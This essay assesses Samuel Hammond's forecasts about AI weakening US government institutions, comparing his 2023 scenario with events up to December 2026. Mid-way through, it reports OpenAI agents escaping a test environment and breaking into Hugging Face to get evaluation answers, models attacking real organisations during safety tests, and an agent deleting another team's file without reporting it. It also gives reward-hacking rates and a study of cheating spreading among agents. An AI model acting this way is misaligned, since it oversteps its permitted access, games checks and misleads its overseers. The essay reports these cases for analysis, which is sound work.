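- **The structure of agencies.** Work could move into one central system, with few officials who ever meet the public. This might be faster and more consistent, but it would let a handful of people control what thousands of officials do now.
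- **Democratic feedback.** A "digital twin", a model of one citizen's views, might comment or even vote for that citizen. The government would hear far more from the public, though citizens might stop taking part themselves.

Easy monitoring also removes the leniency in how existing laws are enforced. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time and police mostly let it go, but a regulator can see every instance when a machine does it. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to enforce them loosely, so a government that enforced all of them perfectly could become oppressive without passing new ones.

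The paper's safeguards include software that can analyse encrypted data without exposing it, research into how AI models reach their decisions, agencies in which people supervise the AI and answer for its mistakes, and small trials before wide adoption. Most of these guard against a despotic state. The paper proposes less against an absent state, mainly standards for private users of AGI and updated antitrust law. All the safeguards require a government that can design and enforce rules in time, which Hammond doubts governments can do.

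### Refounding the government on purpose

Hammond hopes the United States can rebuild its government deliberately, as he thinks it did under Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and partly during the Great Society of the 1960s. He told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that he thought the Trump administration was attempting another such reset. The main instrument of that attempt was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond had imagined an "Uber for governance", in which competing software platforms would take over public functions, and wrote that this strategy for disrupting bureaucracy seemed to be taking shape in DOGE.

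By mid-2025 he was calling DOGE "a huge mixed bag". He still thought deep reform would take something like it, free of the usual political constraints. He attributed its early attack on USAID, the foreign aid agency, to the president's order to pause foreign aid. He praised its less visible work on modernisation. At the Department of Health and Human Services, for example, staff could not share files because their offices used different systems.

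Critics doubt that DOGE was the right kind of reform. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* distinguishes it sharply from efforts on the left and centre-right to make the bureaucracy more effective. The UnPopulist's *No, We Do Not Need a 'Good' DOGE* argues that using unconstitutional methods to restore liberal government would be self-defeating. Hammond's own analysis partly supports the critics. He says the Food and Drug Administration can't simply replace slow clinical trials with simulations, because the law requires the trials, so its speed depends on how fast Congress can legislate. The refoundings under Lincoln and Roosevelt produced constitutional amendments and major statutes. DOGE could cut staff and merge computer systems, but it could not change the laws that Hammond sees as the obstacle.

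In his February 2026 interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed two foreign models of government. One was Estonia's "government-as-API", in which software can call on state services directly. The other was the United Arab Emirates, which he presented as a preview of government after scarcity, although in 2023 he had grouped Gulf monarchies with Chinese-style police states. When the host raised the treatment of guest workers, Hammond answered that conditions were better than in some neighbouring countries and described the Emirates as a force for a more secular and liberal Islam.

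A listener objected that the UAE is a far bleaker model of a future with AGI, because it is probably backing the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war. The listener cited estimates from satellite images that the group killed about 60,000 residents of the city of El Fasher. The UAE denies supporting the group. The model also has a theoretical problem, which is that rulers with large oil revenues need little from most of the people they govern. AGI could put other governments in the same position, and society would then lose much of the bargaining power that keeps a country in the corridor.

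### Would it happen fast enough, or go further?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to unfold. New AI methods can appear quickly, but companies then have to build products from them, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress, made a similar case. The first practical steam engine dates from 1712, steam locomotives came about a century later, and the railways at first increased the demand for horses. Crawford guessed in 2024 that the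 AI transition would also take decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. The usage figures are also more than two years old. But part of Hammond's argument holds even if diffusion is slow, because it only requires government to be slower than everyone else. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no process for following up.

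So slow diffusion is a bigger problem for some of his predictions than for others. People can use chatbots to file lawsuits before businesses reorganize around AI, so the courts could be overwhelmed with filings while most of the economy works much as before. But a private replacement for the drug regulator would need doctors, insurers and judges to accept its approvals, and that kind of change has usually taken decades.

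In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers who see only a narrow path to a good future underrate how well liberal institutions have avoided predicted crises. Hammond's own history contains an example. Bullock and colleagues write that democracies survived the mass politics of the industrial age by adopting social security and formal collective bargaining. But Hammond could count those reforms as regime change too, since he calls Roosevelt's presidency a refounding. With a definition that broad, successful adaptation and collapse would both confirm his forecast. It is fairly safe to predict that institutions will change a great deal, so the prediction worth testing is the riskier one that governments will lose functions to private bodies.

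Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond that AI would unsettle American institutions. But when Hammond wrote that bureaucracies were highly exposed and would need "firmware-level" reforms, Mowshowitz replied that this was "severely underselling what is coming". He expects that if AI advances far enough to make existing institutions obsolete, their obsolescence will be the least of our problems.

They also disagreed about the remedy. *Ninety-five theses on AI* calls for a Congress more productive than any since Roosevelt's time. Mowshowitz saw no prospect of one, and preferred that Congress get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react. Their disagreement reflects different views of how far AI will go. Hammond's argument mostly concerns a world in which people still control their AI systems. If they lose that control, how governments and companies should divide the work will matter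 much less.

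## His 2023 scenario compared with events up to December 2026

Hammond gave dates for his argument in "AI and Leviathan: Part III", which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 11 September 2023. The scenario assumes that AI keeps improving along its existing path and that the US government "evolves minimally or not at all". He called it "informed speculation" and offered it mainly for scenario planning, so it would be unfair to hold him to every date.

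| Period | AI and the economy | Government and society |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Most web content becomes synthetic. AI automates routine office work, and science speeds up. | AI malware spreads. States rush to nationalise compute and telecoms. |
| 2028–2031 | AGI becomes possible by 2029. Cognitive job losses mount. | Washington regulates frontier AI companies, but Congress mostly flails. |
| 2032–2035 | Three people with teams of AIs can build a multi-billion-dollar company. | Lawsuits swamp the courts, tax audits collapse and private regulators appear. |
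| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots arrive. Growth passes 5 percent a year. | Families leave public schools, and neighbourhoods run their own surveillance. |
| 2040 onward | Energy is cheap and production local. A first superintelligence is ready to switch on near 2045. | America is a patchwork of private cities and would otherwise be a failed state. |

### The predictions for 2024 to 2027

Hammond expected the vast majority of content on the internet to be synthetic within a few years. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles. AI-written articles overtook human ones in November 2024, and their share then levelled off at around half. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample left out video and social media. Half of new articles is a huge change from 2022 but not the vast majority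 of the web, so this prediction has partly come true.

Hammond correctly predicted that news organisations and Hollywood would fight AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Hammond's think tank filed a brief in the OpenAI copyright litigation in October 2026. But the prediction was easy, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he published it.

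In Hammond's scenario, AI automates office work, and this has partly happened. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Agents can probably also do much of the data collection and compliance work Hammond had in mind, since the index includes harder projects such as design and animation.

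It is less clear whether firms have cut staff as a result. Hammond expected something like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labour market and found no clear disruption. Both findings can be right, since young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. But both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they can't show whether the downsizing has begun since.

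Hammond also predicted that several "weakly agentic AIs" would leak onto the internet and infect computers, reminding experts of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled much of the early internet in 1988. The closest event came in July 2026. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In August, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

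These agents escaped and were far more capable than the "weakly agentic" programs he described. But they pursued particular targets rather than spreading from machine to machine like a worm. People have also used AI for deliberate attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. This part of his scenario also seems partly borne out.

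The rush to nationalise computing power has not happened. Governments have subsidised data centres and controlled who may buy advanced chips, and Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that China was putting about $138 billion of state-backed money into its build-out. But frontier developers still own their compute or rent it from other companies. Hammond opposed a secret federal data centre for building AI, arguing that it would be dangerous and that private companies would move faster.

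Hammond's prediction that science "starts accelerating" is his clearest success, though it greatly understated what happened in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Earlier in the year, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026).

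AI research also seems to be speeding up. The evaluation nonprofit METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

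### Is AGI on course for 2029?

Hammond took his 2029 date for AGI from Epoch AI's compute forecast. METR's "time horizon" offers one way to judge whether that date is still plausible. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

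Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with this measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that her January prediction of a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year was much too low. METR had just estimated 12 hours for a new Claude model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The November figure was close to Cotra's original prediction, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

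Reading a date for AGI straight off this trend could put it too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it applied to the calculation above, it would delay year-long tasks by 18 months, into 2030. The delay would be longer if real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October.

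The gap probably comes from the kind of work that benchmarks measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, making it easy for developers to train models on these tasks.

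AI has developed less evenly than Hammond expected. He imagined huge, inefficient models that could imitate a person on most tasks, followed by cheaper ones that learned jobs by watching. Instead, models have solved famous mathematical problems but still fall short on most freelance projects. They have passed his 2029 milestone in some subjects and may well miss it in others.

His sixteen-year gap between AGI and superintelligence looks much less plausible now. In the scenario, shortages of data and compute prevent a rapid take-off. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration, and by November 2026 Hammond was calling frontier models superintelligent, though by a looser definition. The gap matters because the scenario was meant to show that AI could wreck institutions before we needed them to handle superintelligence. If superintelligence comes within a few years of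 AGI, there is little time for the slow decay he described, and the government that has to deal with superintelligence would be much like today's.

### Do bigger models become easier to control?

Hammond wrote that in 2028 to 2031 the alignment problem "turns out to get easier with scale" and the biggest models prove "eminently controllable". He defended this to the Center for Humane Technology in 2025, saying that the most powerful language models were vastly more controllable than those of two or three years earlier, but he added that reinforcement learning would bring "a whole host of other problems". His host Aza Raskin objected that OpenAI's o3 model deceived people more than its predecessors. Hammond didn't think this was insurmountable.

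One of those problems is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

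| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's two Gemini 4 models fit Hammond's claim. Neon is larger than Hydrogen, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), and cheats less than half as often. Anthropic's models don't fit it, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheat equally often even though Fable scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Cheating rates differ much more between developers than within either pair, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more than how big they are.

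Alignment has gone less badly than some researchers feared, and gradual progress explains this better than scale does. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying that developers can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models". Each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, so developers can find a fault and fix it before the next release. This would become harder if AI research sped up a great deal.

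A low rate of cheating in single agents is also a poor guide to how teams behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Hammond expected the companies of the early 2030s to run on teams of interacting AIs, where cheating that spreads this way would cause trouble.

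"Eminently controllable" is therefore too strong for 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which now has the lowest cheating rate. Its newer models may well be safer than those agents were, but Gray Swan's scenarios test ordinary tasks, and a break-in during a security evaluation is a different kind of failure. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute's measurements of cheating are also lower bounds, because its automated monitor can miss cases.

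Hammond also expected legal risk to drive the most ambitious open-source developers underground. Instead, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot publish capable models openly, and these models were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's test. Even if the leading companies stop their own models from cheating, less reliable models will be freely available.

### Has the government receded?

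The US government acted on frontier AI earlier than Hammond expected, since he placed the first serious regulation of AI companies between 2028 and 2031. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes what the government did in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

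The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In Hammond's scenario for the early 2030s, the FTC can enforce only a sliver of its "increasingly anachronistic" jurisdiction, but in 2026 it was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices against two of the most important AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also planned to propose an AI incident warning system to China, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

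These events are evidence against the picture of a passive government, but much weaker evidence about whether agencies will lose their everyday functions. Officials can stop one of the few frontier developers with a single order, whereas auditing millions of tax returns or reviewing a surge of new drugs takes staff and working computer systems. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, but this was a political decision and not a result of private AI services making those employees unnecessary.

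Hammond expected private forms of regulation to emerge in the early 2030s, but they may be arriving early. Much of the public evidence on how AI models behave already comes from private bodies such as METR and Gray Swan. One weakness of this arrangement is that, in METR's case, the company under assessment could decide what the public saw. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the government, so the work is not entirely private.

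No one has shown that the courts are overwhelmed. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by AI. Many of these people had no lawyer, which fits Hammond's expectation that AI would help more people sue. But such mistakes could increase without any rise in the number of lawsuits. Hammond's prediction is for 2032 to 2035, so it is too early to judge it on this basis.

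Some signs of overload have appeared elsewhere. In November 2026 Mowshowitz noted another weekly rise in computer failures that operators blamed on AI traffic or hurried security patches, though he clearly doubted that none were attacks. American output grew by about 2 percent in 2025, far below the more than 5 percent in Hammond's scenario for the late 2030s, but that period is still at least nine years away.

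### Why the political forecast is hard to refute

AI progress has matched Hammond's timetable more closely than institutional change has, and in mathematics it is well ahead. His political forecast could still be right, because he expected most of the institutional damage after 2031. But this difference means that his success in forecasting AI gives little extra reason to trust his political forecast.

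The larger difficulty is the scenario's assumption that government barely adapts. If agencies are still doing their jobs in 2035, Hammond could say that they adapted, so the scenario never applied. If they have lost those jobs, he could say that they failed to adapt, as he warned. The scenario can be wrong only if government barely adapts and still keeps its functions, and people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as barely adapting. The 2026 export controls show how hard that is. They were a forceful response to AI, but officials used an old legal tool and left the agencies much as they were.

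Some of the predicted outcomes could also come about for other reasons. Hammond expected a backlog of AI-designed drugs to lead states to pass laws that bypass the Food and Drug Administration. Montana passed such laws in 2023 and 2025 after lobbying by advocates of life extension, although there was no such backlog. He also expected tax audits to collapse, but audit rates had already fallen sharply in the 2010s because Congress cut the Internal Revenue Service's budget.

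Hammond made one political prediction that doesn't depend on which path the country takes. In the second "AI and Leviathan" essay, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he called it "certain" that the US government of 2040 will look as different to us as that of the 1940s would have looked to people before industrialisation. Between 1816 and 1940, the federal government grew from about 5,000 civilian employees to about a million, and it came to run a national pension system and regulate the stock market. In 2026 its main agencies are still recognisable, and fourteen years is a short time for a change of that size. The prediction could fail even if the government adapts well, provided it does so through modest reforms.

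The scenario would be easier to test one government function at a time. For drugs, we could count the government as standing still if the law still requires the same sequence of human trials in 2035. If it does, and AI has greatly increased the number of promising drugs, but patients still get nearly all new medicines through the Food and Drug Administration, then Hammond was wrong about drugs.
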